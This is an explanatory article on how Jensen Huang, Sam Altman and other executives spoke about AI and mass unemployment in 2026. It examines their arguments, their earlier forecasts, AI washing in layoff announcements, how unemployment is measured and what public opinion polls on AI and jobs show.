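# Jensen Huang and Sam Altman on AI and mass unemployment, May 2026

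## What Huang and Altman said in May 2026

In the last week of May 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both said that warnings of mass unemployment from artificial intelligence (AI) were overblown. Huang was speaking in an interview with the Singapore broadcaster CNA (Channel NewsAsia), where he also criticised chief executives who blame AI for layoffs. Altman told a business conference in Sydney that he did not expect a "jobs apocalypse", a phrase he and the press use for rapid, economy-wide job loss caused by AI.

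Since OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2022, executives, economists and politicians had disagreed over whether generative AI (programs that produce text, computer code or images on request) would replace office workers faster than the economy could find them other work. Altman was among those who had warned that it might.

Nvidia designs the processors that run most large AI models. In the quarter it had just reported, data centres brought in $75.2 billion of its record $81.6 billion revenue, according to Fore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he criticizes everything*. Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and still runs it. He stepped down on 12 November 2026, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges businesses to use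 its models. Both companies earn more as employers adopt AI.

### Huang's argument from dates

Huang spoke to CNA in Taiwan, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Criticizes CEOs Who Blame AI for Job Cuts* (2026). Tan (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says CEOs who blame AI for layoffs are giving...*, reported his remarks on Monday 25 May. Huang said AI had become "productive and useful only six months ago", or around November 2025, but some companies had been "laying people off two years ago because of AI", or around mid-2024. By his reasoning, AI could not have caused those layoffs because it was not yet useful.

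He then said executives had cited AI "to sound smart" and called it irresponsible to scare people in this way, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report that CTV News published. He did not name any companies.

The argument is valid, but only for layoffs up to late 2025. Many of the layoffs in the news when Huang spoke were much more recent. The week before, the British bank Standard Chartered had announced that it would cut more than 7,000 jobs over four years and replace some staff with technology. By Huang's own account, AI was useful by then. His only argument that could apply to such layoffs was looser. He said that AI "has just arrived" and asked how people could already be losing jobs to it.

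His timeline also assumes that AI became useful everywhere at once. A program may answer routine customer queries well enough to replace some staff long before it can write dependable software, so the turning point could come years earlier for a call centre than for a software company. AI can also contribute to layoffs without taking over anyone's work. Meta, the owner of Facebook, laid off staff in May partly to pay for data centres and AI chips (Shibu, 2026, *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs*).

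Huang advised workers to learn to use AI tools. Open Magazine's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Slams ‘Lazy’ AI Job Loss Narrative* gives the fullest account of this part of the interview. Huang said people would lose their jobs to "somebody who learnt AI better than you", not to AI itself. He compared AI to the personal computer, which he said took nobody's job, although people who did not learn to use one "were left behind".

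That may be good advice for an individual, but it doesn't settle what will happen to the total number of jobs. Suppose an employer has two accountants and no more work than before, but one accountant using AI can now do all of it. The one who learnt AI keeps their job and the other loses theirs, so Huang's sentence is true of both even though there is one job fewer.

Shibu reports that he also wanted the industry to give a "balanced" account, which would admit the need for security and guardrails but would be "optimistic so that people want to be part of it". Some weeks earlier, according to Ma (2026), he had said that predictions of an AI apocalypse would backfire.

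### Altman in Sydney

Altman appeared by video link on 26 May at Accelerate AI, a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference for about 800 customers, technologists and policymakers. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, interviewed him. According to the bank's own account, *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), Altman said OpenAI's predictions had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about social and economic effects.

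His example was entry-level white-collar jobs (such as junior programmer, analyst or customer-support agent). He had thought AI would have eliminated more of them "by now", and he was delighted to be wrong.

Altman took back a forecast about timing. TechCentral carried a Reuters report with a longer version of his answer. In it, he recalled people telling him that he could have spared the world a lot of "fear mongering", and replied that he had seen a real risk at the time and thought it right to discuss it. His last sentence breaks off at "and it still may", but it is clear enough that he meant the risk has not gone away.

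Reuters also noted that he cited no job numbers, so it is hard to say how large his error was. For example, if he had expected AI to eliminate 10% of junior office jobs by 2026, he could have given the same answer whether he now believed it had eliminated 2% or none.

Altman's reason for changing his mind came from his experience of letting an AI system answer his emails and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The replies were labelled as coming from "Sam's AI". He found this "surprisingly dehumanising to watch", according to Morrissey in *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*, and went back to answering some of the messages himself. He said that answering messages takes up a large part of his time, but that he could not imagine handing the task to an AI soon. He concluded that people care about dealing with other people, that many jobs have a human part which AI will not replace, and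 that the outlook for jobs was therefore "very different than we thought".

This is thin evidence about employment. A preference for human contact protects a job only if someone will pay for it. People who write to the head of OpenAI usually want him to answer personally, and few junior employees are in that position. Much entry-level office work produces spreadsheets, software tests, first drafts of contracts and other things whose recipients never learn who made them. Customer support is a harder case because it does consist of contact between people, but a customer with a lost parcel may care more about getting the parcel than about talking to a person.

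AFP covered both events in a single report, which presented the industry's leading figures as stepping back from dire predictions under growing public hostility. It also mentioned the expected stock-market listings of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Of the two men, only Altman took back a prediction, since Huang, by AFP's own account, had long argued that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced.

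### Comyn's warning on the same day

Altman's host was less reassuring. In *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, an article for *The Australian Financial Review* that Commonwealth Bank republished on the day of the conference, Comyn (2026) wrote that at the bank, as at many large organisations, "some work will be done by smaller teams". He expected some roles to decline, others to grow, and many to keep their titles while their tasks changed. He also expected some careers to progress faster, because staff with AI could take on complex work sooner.

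Comyn thought it was wrong to play this down. He wrote that an employer of the bank's size had a duty to avoid "false reassurance", and that workers who weren't warned would only be "surprised later". He pointed to the bank's $90 million programme to retrain staff and move them into other roles. Morrissey reports that, at the conference, Comyn said he had noticed more uncertainty and anxiety among his employees.

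Comyn decides how many people his bank employs, so his article is better evidence about the bank's intentions than Altman's impressions are about the whole economy. But the article is not a forecast of mass unemployment. Comyn and Altman could both be right, because a bank with smaller teams may set up more of them, and people who leave a bank may find work elsewhere.

### Layoffs, displacement and unemployment

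Part of the disagreement comes from terms that are easy to confuse. A layoff is an employer's decision to end jobs for business reasons, not because of anything the worker did. Layoffs make news because large companies usually announce them.

A company can also shrink by hiring more slowly, and it may then have no layoffs to announce. Suppose a firm has 1,000 support agents and 200 quit every year. If the firm stops replacing them, it will have 800 agents a year later without having laid anyone off. The 200 people who would have been hired, many of them young, miss out on jobs they never held, so they aren't counted as laid off. Entry-level jobs are especially likely to disappear this way, so a count of layoffs could miss much of the effect that Altman had once expected.

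Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or program now does the work, whether or not the worker soon finds another. Unemployment is a different measure: it counts people who have no job and are looking for one. The unemployment rate is their share of the labour force, or

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed).

In a country with a labour force of 100 million and 4 million unemployed, the unemployment rate is 4 per cent. If AI displaces a million workers in a year, 900,000 of them find other jobs that year, and nothing else changes, unemployment grows by 100,000 and the rate rises only to 4.1 per cent. The rate can also rise sharply in a recession in which AI displaces nobody, and it can fall when discouraged people stop looking for work, because they are no longer counted in the labour force.

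Many of the alarming figures in this debate measure AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for, rather than layoffs or unemployment. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published a month before the Sydney conference, covers 921 occupations and 148 million jobs in the United States and rejects reading technical exposure as a forecast of displacement. An occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers want to deal with a person, an institution needs a human to hold accountable, or the work requires physical presence and judgement. Lower costs may also raise demand so much that an industry employs more people.

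Altman drew the first of those reasons from his inbox. OpenAI's version is more careful, since it allows the pull of human contact to be strong in some occupations and weak in others. The company accordingly sorts jobs into four groups: jobs at risk of automation, jobs that AI will reorganise, jobs likely to grow and jobs that AI will barely affect.

### Attribution and AI washing

The cause a company gives for a layoff may or may not be the actual cause. AI washing means blaming AI for layoffs that happened for other reasons. Huang was describing this practice when he spoke of executives who wanted to sound smart.

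Even careful reporting can confuse job cuts that companies attribute to AI with job cuts that AI caused. Shibu's article opens by saying that AI "has led to" 49,135 job cuts so far in 2026. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks the reasons companies cite for job cuts. If Huang is right about AI washing, the figure overstates the cuts AI has caused. It could also understate them, since a company may replace people with software but attribute the cuts to restructuring.

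Comyn wrote that what companies now attribute to AI has several causes: genuine automation, pressure from the business cycle, earlier hiring decisions, and attempts to force faster change by cutting staff first. All four can contribute to a single layoff. A bank that hired too many people in a boom, has falling profits and has also automated some paperwork would not be lying if it mentioned AI, but it would be leaving out most of the explanation. AI washing is therefore often a matter of degree, and showing that a company had other motives does not show that AI played no part.

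### Three separate questions

There are three separate questions here: whether AI has already cost many jobs, whether companies that blame it for layoffs are telling the truth, and whether mass unemployment is still to come. For example, companies could have exaggerated AI's role in layoffs in 2024 and still describe it accurately in 2028.

Huang came close to denying that AI had caused any job losses so far, since he could not see how a technology that had only just arrived could already be putting people out of work. Altman said there had been fewer losses than he expected, which leaves open the possibility that there had been some. According to Commonwealth Bank, he also said that business adoption of AI coding tools was among the fastest he had ever seen for a new technology, which is a reason to doubt that six months is too short for AI to have any effect. Programming is a natural place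 to look for any early job losses. For the economy as a whole, AFP noted that most economic institutions, most recently the European Central Bank, had found only minor effects on employment.

Huang addressed whether employers are honest when they attribute layoffs to AI, but Altman's reported remarks in Sydney did not. Huang accused "many of the CEOs" who link AI to job loss of laziness and vanity more than deliberate deceit. When Altman distanced himself from "some of the companies in our space", he meant AI developers that predict a jobs apocalypse, not employers that explain their layoffs.

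Huang was more confident than Altman about the future. He thought it "very likely" that there would be more jobs in five years, because AI would make companies more productive and profitable. But higher profit does not by itself lead to hiring, since a profitable company can also pay its shareholders or buy more chips. Altman did not think a jobs apocalypse was coming, but he did not rule it out. He gave two explanations for the small job losses so far, and they have different implications for the future. If junior jobs have survived because people want to deal with people, they may well last. But he also told Comyn that economic adoption was "still very early", and that it would be "psychologically convenient" to pretend the changes were far off. If the jobs have survived mainly because most companies have not yet put the technology to full use, the small losses up to May 2026 are poor evidence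 about later years. Altman expected companies to need a little longer to turn AI into measurable productivity gains, and said he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking about those gains a year later. Workers may have more reason for concern if the gains do appear, because higher productivity also lets an employer do the same work with fewer people.

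## The record of statements: who changed position and who did not

On the day Altman spoke in Sydney, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that two of the most influential chief executives in technology had spent a year warning that AI would gut white-collar employment and were now "admitting they were wrong". Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did make such a forecast, but his statements in May 2026 fall short of a retraction. Altman did retract something, although a year earlier he had publicly argued almost the opposite. Huang had made no such forecast.

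### Amodei's forecast and its repetition

Much of the argument goes back to a forecast that Amodei gave Axios in May 2025. He said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment could reach 20 per cent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*). Few other executives have specified which jobs, how many and by when, which is probably why interviewers keep asking his rivals about this forecast.

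Counted from May 2025, the one to five years in Amodei's forecast run from May 2026 to May 2030. That period had only just begun when Huang and Altman spoke, so small job losses up to then cannot refute the forecast. Its wording, "could" and "as high as", also allows Amodei to say that he was only describing a risk.

Some retellings exaggerate Amodei's forecast. Rogelberg writes that Amodei claimed AI could eliminate 50 per cent of white-collar jobs, but leaves out the word "entry-level". If one in five white-collar jobs is entry-level, half of the entry-level jobs is only 10 per cent of all white-collar jobs, so the omission makes the forecast five times as large.

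Amodei repeated the figure in January 2026, first at the World Economic Forum in Davos and then in a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", according to *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast as* (Kahn, 2026). He again allowed one to five years, which moves the last date from May 2030 to January 2031 if the count restarts. That is only eight months later, but the deadline would never arrive if he kept renewing the forecast with the same window.

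Few of the executives Kahn met at Davos agreed with Amodei. Kahn also recalled Amodei's projection that AI would write up to 90 per cent of code by the end of 2025. This seems to have come true at Anthropic, but at other software companies the share was between 25 and 40 per cent. Kahn suspected that Amodei's experience at his own company had skewed his sense of how fast others could adopt the technology. If he made the same mistake in his jobs forecast, the losses could still come, but later than he predicted.

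Amodei's supposed retraction came in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent, which expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. Anyone who firmly believed this would have to expect AI to eliminate fewer than half of entry-level jobs, so Rogelberg was right to notice a change of tone. But Amodei was describing what happens if AI automates most of a job and stops there, and he gave no new figure or date for job losses.

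In the week that Altman spoke in Sydney, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Axios presented this as Anthropic doubling down on its warning, one day after Rogelberg had presented the company's chief executive as backing away from it. Olah's claim is weaker than the 2025 forecast because it has no number or date, but after it, it is hard to believe that the company had abandoned the warning.

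### Altman from 2023 to 2025

Altman has usually predicted losses and gains together. In a 2023 interview for *The Atlantic*'s "Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?", he complained that many people working on AI pretended it would only ever supplement workers. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," he said. Marketing AI Institute's *Jobs Are Definitely Going to Go Away, Full Stop* summarised the article, and Mind Matters' *OpenAI CEO* (2023) quoted the passage.

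That flat prediction of loss has no number or date, and would come true if a handful of occupations vanished. In June of the same year, Altman had said that, for now, AI was more likely to make workers "dramatically more efficient" than to replace them, according to Fortune (2023). He also leaned towards a recent argument by Arvind Krishna of IBM and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, that shrinking populations would leave too few people to do the necessary work. Schmidt thought the shortage would last at least 30 years.

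Altman returned to the subject several times in June 2025, shortly after Amodei's forecast. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, Altman (2025) counted "whole classes of jobs going away" among the very hard parts of the coming years, but added that people would find new things to do, as they had after the industrial revolution. On his brother Jack's podcast, Uncapped, he said that "a lot of jobs will go away" and that many more would change dramatically. He also said that people had always been good at finding new ways to be useful to each other, and that he was "not a believer that that ever runs out", according to Fore (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD*.

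Rogelberg's article relies on the podcast as evidence of Altman's earlier "prophecy", but even the version it prints includes his expectation that many other jobs would replace the many lost. Altman was predicting upheaval, possibly painful, but not mass unemployment.

The clearest evidence against the headline comes from a live recording of *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast, that same month. The hosts asked Altman and Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, whether they agreed with Amodei that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. "No, I don't," Altman replied, according to Barchart. Lightcap said OpenAI worked with every kind of business and had not yet seen companies replace entry-level jobs wholesale. When a host mentioned listeners who had lost their jobs as junior programmers, Altman accepted that whole categories of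 jobs might disappear and that there would be "real pain". He expected this change to come faster than earlier technological ones, but he did not think half the jobs would be gone in one, two or five years, because of "the inertia of society".

In the same answer he said that entry-level workers would be "the people that do the best here", because they were the most fluent with the new tools. Lightcap added that companies worried more about employees who had done routine work the same way for 30 years. UC San Diego's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025), a page on the university's careers site, highlighted this view as a sharp contrast with the usual story about junior office jobs. One of the hosts gave a similar account in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, writing that the OpenAI executives thought technology took longer to spread through society than Amodei was suggesting.

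Altman used the phrase "totally, totally gone" only about "some areas" of work, at a conference on bank regulation on 22 July 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), the Deutsche Bank economist Peter Hooper asked him to say more about which areas would lose and gain jobs. Altman first said that the world had far too little labour to meet demand. He then used the phrase and gave one example, customer support, where he claimed that AI could already do everything a human agent could, without transfers or mistakes.

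The rest of his answer was about work that would survive. He thought ChatGPT diagnosed better than most doctors, but he would not trust his health to it without a human doctor. He said programmers had become ten times as productive, but the world might want a hundred or even a thousand times as much software. He expected robots to become a serious problem for physical work in three to seven years. Earlier in the conversation he had said that "no one knows what happens next" and that confident predictions about the economy were mostly guesses.

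In August 2025, Altman said that if he were graduating then, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", but also that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*).

### Altman in 2026

Altman criticised AI washing three months before Huang did. At a summit in India in February 2026, he told CNBC-TV18 that some companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that there was also "some real displacement". *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he expected people to find new kinds of jobs and AI's effect on existing ones to "begin to be palpable" in the next few years.

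Altman was gloomier on 11 March, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock. He said almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". But he also said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this would change if people in many current jobs could not "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. He did not think anyone knew what to do about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, also reports his warning that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment". In December he had described himself as "not a long-term jobs doomer". The two remarks are compatible, since the December one was about what comes after the next few years.

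Altman had used the same qualification in a post on X before the Sydney conference, calling "jobs doomerism" "likely long-term wrong", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*.

About a week after Sydney, Altman went further in an interview with CNBC, which Outlook Business covered in *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. He said that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most, and that those that talked about AI layoffs were generally adopting it the least. His observation may be accurate, but it is weak evidence that adopting AI causes companies to hire. A company with rising sales has money for both new staff and new software, so hiring and AI adoption would rise together even if AI reduced the number of people needed for each task. He was also speaking of companies he knew,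 many of which are presumably OpenAI's customers.

In July Altman told the Relentless podcast that he did not expect AI to shorten the working week and that people would be "much busier" than they had imagined, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*. He had made the same point at the Federal Reserve a year earlier, joking that he was still waiting for the four-hour week that the industrial revolution was supposed to bring.

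In October, Altman told Stanford's business school that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, faster and more cheaply than people. He said it would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but that this would take longer than many expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*).

### What Altman withdrew

In Sydney, Altman said he had been wrong about how fast AI would eliminate entry-level white-collar jobs. He had expected more of them to be gone by May 2026. eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* also quotes him calling this "an area where my intuitions were just off".

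"Intuitions" may be the right word, because it is hard to find a published forecast that matches them. Altman's best-known warnings from 2023 to March 2026 give no figure or date for entry-level jobs, and on Hard Fork he said junior workers would do best. The closest match is a remark from early June 2025, reported by Fore, that AI could already perform the tasks of an entry-level employee. That was a claim about what AI could do, not about how many employers would act on it, though many people would have heard it as a warning. Altman may have privately expected worse than he said in public, in which case his public position changed less in May 2026 than his private one.

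Altman had probably given up the faster timetable before he said so in Sydney. In the February interview, he said that the effect of AI on jobs would only begin to be palpable over the next few years, so he could not also have expected it to eliminate a large share of junior office jobs within three months.

His explanation was older still. In Sydney he said that handing his messages to an AI had taught him how much people care about dealing with other people. *The Gentle Singularity* had already described this as people's lasting advantage over AI: they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. His feeling about email does seem new. On Hard Fork he had said he would love to wake up to a drafted reply to every message, to approve or edit, though he did not want the AI to act while he slept.

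Altman gave CNBC a different explanation. "I think I underestimated how jagged these models are going to be," he said, meaning that they do some things extremely well and others badly. His example of a weakness was supervising long, complex tasks. This explanation is in tension with his claim in Sydney that OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology and wrong about society, because misjudging what the models can do is an error about the technology. It is also less comforting, because people may go on preferring other people indefinitely, but engineers are working to remove the jaggedness. In March, Altman had predicted that companies would very soon trust AI agents with tasks lasting days or weeks.

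Axios overstated the retraction. It reported that Altman had been wrong about projections that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs, but his quoted words in Sydney concerned only how quickly entry-level jobs were disappearing. His October prediction about "wide swaths" of jobs shows that he still expected AI to take over much existing work. He had not withdrawn his prediction about customer support, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* (2026), which treats the May remarks as a change in the timing and shape of the disruption. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* points out that OpenAI's mission statement still commits the company to building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

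### Huang since 2023

Huang's statements vary much less. The oldest one here, from a graduation speech at National Taiwan University in May 2023, comes closest to conceding large losses. He acknowledged that AI would make many jobs obsolete, according to Shin (2023), in *Nvidia’s CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work*. "Many" is Shin's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of the scale Huang had in mind. Huang expected new professions to appear at the same time, such as AI safety engineers and specialists in writing requests for chatbots. He also used an early version of his 2026 line, that AI would not take people's jobs but "someone who's an expert with A.I. will".

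When an interviewer brought up Amodei's forecast at a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, according to Fortune (2025). Huang and Altman had both publicly rejected the forecast about a year before newspapers reported that the industry was backing away from it.

A month later Huang told CNN that productivity gains would turn into job losses "if the world runs out of ideas". *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his reasoning that productivity and employment had risen together for 300 years because people always had more things they wanted to make. A company that only keeps doing what it already does will need fewer workers once they become more productive. By this reasoning, a single company or industry can shed many jobs without the world running out of ideas, so long as new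 ideas create work elsewhere.

Huang's concessions in 2026 were of the same kind. In January he admitted that some jobs would disappear, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled in July. In April he told an audience at Stanford that most people were unlikely to lose a job to AI, and that it was more likely that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI". He presumably meant that most people who lose their jobs will lose them to someone who uses AI, since the literal claim implies far greater job losses than Amodei ever forecast. Angelo (2026) reported the remark in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI* and described Huang as "steadfast" in his view that AI would not cause mass layoffs.

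Huang also told the Stanford audience that the purpose of a job and the tasks in it are "related but not the same". He expanded on this in July at an event for start-up founders in San Francisco, using radiologists and software engineers as examples. He said AI would automate many tasks and change every job, but the purpose of the job would remain, and companies would use the time saved to do more. He called the story of AI destroying jobs "exactly backwards", but he also made the much weaker claim that automating tasks "doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs".

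In September Huang attacked predictions more generally, but mostly predictions of catastrophe. He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the AI leaders who stirred up such fears must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, published two days after Hong's report, he said "Enough predictions", asked people to be "evidence based" and worried that fear about jobs would keep young people from going to college (summarised in Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang's own view that there would very likely be more jobs in five years is also a prediction. Its main support is the history of earlier technologies, which is real evidence but cannot show that AI will follow the same pattern.

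Huang therefore did not "walk back" his position. If his emphasis changed at all, it became more optimistic. In 2023 he said, in Shin's paraphrase, that many jobs would become obsolete, and in May 2026 he came close to denying that AI had yet eliminated any. Both statements are consistent with his underlying view that AI will remove some jobs and create more.

### Other executives

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline, but reporters disagree about what he predicted. Rogelberg reports that he said AI would be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months. Angelo reports that he agreed with Amodei that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear, in about the same time. AI could easily gain that ability without employers cutting half of those jobs. Angelo was writing in April 2026, so the 18 months end by October 2027 at the latest.

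Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had warned by July 2025 that AI would reduce its corporate workforce. Like Comyn at Commonwealth Bank, he was talking about jobs he controls. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs agreed with Huang and, like him, had nothing to withdraw. Solomon had argued since at least late 2025 that the panic was overblown, pointing out that civilian employment in the United States had grown by 145 per cent since 1962.

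### Where the forecasts conflict

In order of date, the main statements were these:

| Speaker and date | Claim | Quantity | Time horizon | Fit with his other statements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, May 2023 | AI makes jobs obsolete and creates new professions | "Many" (paraphrase) | None | Similar concession in January 2026 | Shin |
| Altman, 2023 | Jobs will "go away, full stop" | None | None | Repeated in milder words in 2025 | Mind Matters |
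| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment | Half of those jobs; unemployment up to 20% | One to five years | Job-loss figure repeated January 2026; softer tone May 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Altman, June 2025 | Amodei is wrong; entry-level workers will do best | None | None | Conflicts with the expectation he described in Sydney | Hard Fork |
| Huang, July 2025 | AI costs jobs only if the world runs out of ideas | None | None | Same argument in July 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
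| Altman, July 2025 | Some areas are "totally, totally gone" | One example, customer support | None | "Wide swaths" of jobs in October 2026 | Federal Reserve |
| Altman, February 2026 | The effect on jobs will "begin to be palpable" | None | Next few years | Compatible with what he said in Sydney | Rogelberg |
| Altman, May 2026 | He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level jobs | None | By May 2026 | Withdrawn as he described it | eWeek |
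| Olah, May 2026 | AI may displace labour "at very large scale" | None | None | In line with Amodei's 2025 warning | Axios |
| Altman, October 2026 | AI will entirely handle many current jobs | "Wide swaths" | Slower than many expect | In line with 2025 | Fore |

Most of these claims are too vague to be proved wrong. Amodei's forecast and Huang's expectation of more jobs by 2031 are the exceptions, and they conflict less than the two men's tone suggests. Both would be right if half of entry-level office jobs disappeared while employment grew in construction, health care and occupations that do not exist yet.

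The real conflict is over unemployment. In a labour force of 100 million with 4 per cent unemployed, 96 million people have jobs. If unemployment rose to 20 per cent, Amodei's upper figure, the labour force would have to grow to 120 million to keep 96 million people in work, and no rich country could expect that much growth in five years. If unemployment came near that level and stayed there until 2031, Huang would almost certainly be wrong about the number of jobs.

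## Public hostility, company interests and the effects of the warnings

When Huang and Altman spoke, most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In March 2026, 70 per cent of adults thought it would probably mean fewer job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a May survey in which 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years. Semafor reports that 6 per cent expected more jobs. In June, 71 per cent told Pew Research Center (2026) that they expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

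Far fewer people feared for their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and 48 per cent were not concerned at all. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar worry among 27 per cent of workers, up seven points from a year earlier. The share is higher when the question covers a whole household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June, 53 per cent worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work (Konduparty; sample size from da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*).

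| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults | Will AI increase or decrease job opportunities? | 70% decrease, 7% increase | 56% decrease (April 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University | Same poll; 800 employed adults | How concerned are you that AI may make your job obsolete? | 30% very or somewhat | 21% (April 2025) |
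| Gallup | 4–11 May 2026; 3,270 adults | How will AI affect the number of US jobs in the next ten years? | 79% fewer | 73% (2025) |
| Konduparty | June 2026; 4,531 adults | Do you worry that AI could put you or a household member out of work? | 53% yes | None given |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | 71% fewer, 5% more | 64% fewer (August 2024) |
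| Saad | Published September 2026; workers | Do you worry that technology could make your job obsolete? | 27% yes | 20% (2025) |

### What the polls measure

Small differences between these figures mean little. Gallup's 79 per cent is higher than Pew's 71 per cent, even though Pew asked about a period twice as long. This may be because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 14 per cent chose. Among the people who gave Pew an opinion, 83 per cent expected fewer jobs.

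Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls on people's general view of AI. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Many people choose a middle answer when the pollster offers one, which shrinks both the positive and negative groups. Roser left out polls of online panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly biased.

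The pollsters didn't ask how many jobs AI would eliminate. Someone who expects it to eliminate one job in a hundred gives the same answer as someone who expects it to eliminate half. The polls therefore show that few people agree with Huang that there will be more jobs, but they don't show how many believe Amodei's forecast.

They are also poor evidence about employment itself. A worker can see what is happening in her own office, but she learns about the rest of the economy mostly from the news, which in 2026 was full of warnings from technology executives. People were much gloomier about the wider economy than about their own jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seemed readier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Similarly, in an Economist/YouGov poll taken just after the Sydney conference, 41 per cent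 expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative and 17 per cent mostly or entirely positive, but people were almost evenly split over its effect on their own lives. YouGov (2026) adds that Americans answer this way on many other topics, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

Polls that ask about jobs already lost are easy to misread. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Even a low rate of job loss could produce that figure, because many people may know each person affected. If one person in 500 had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew 150 people picked at random, about 26 per cent would know at least one person who had. Respondents may also be repeating an employer's explanation, so AI washing would raise the figure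 further.

Younger people used AI more and expected worse effects from it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, a higher share than in any older generation, although they also said they knew the most about AI. This fits poorly with Huang's and Altman's picture of young people who master the tools and do well, though people can be skilled with a tool and still have good reason to fear it.

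The same poll gives some support to Altman's argument that people want to deal with people. Pollsters asked respondents to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 per cent wanted both to read their scan, 14 per cent wanted only the human and 3 per cent only the AI. Eighty per cent would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. But respondents gave up nothing by asking for a human in a poll, and some patients might change their minds if they had to pay extra or wait another week. A hospital could also satisfy the 81 per cent with fewer radiologists, each checking more scans.

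Public opinion of AI was no better in the autumn. Berkowitz reported on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October, in which people who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but people who did not expect it to create jobs outnumbered those who did by 30 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults polled in late September thought AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority. Respondents could want that protection without expecting to need it themselves.

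Fear could still affect employment indirectly, because households that expect to lose income may spend less. In *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, Brown and Rothschild (2026) suggest that AI may not be taking Americans' jobs yet but that fear of it may already be hurting their confidence.

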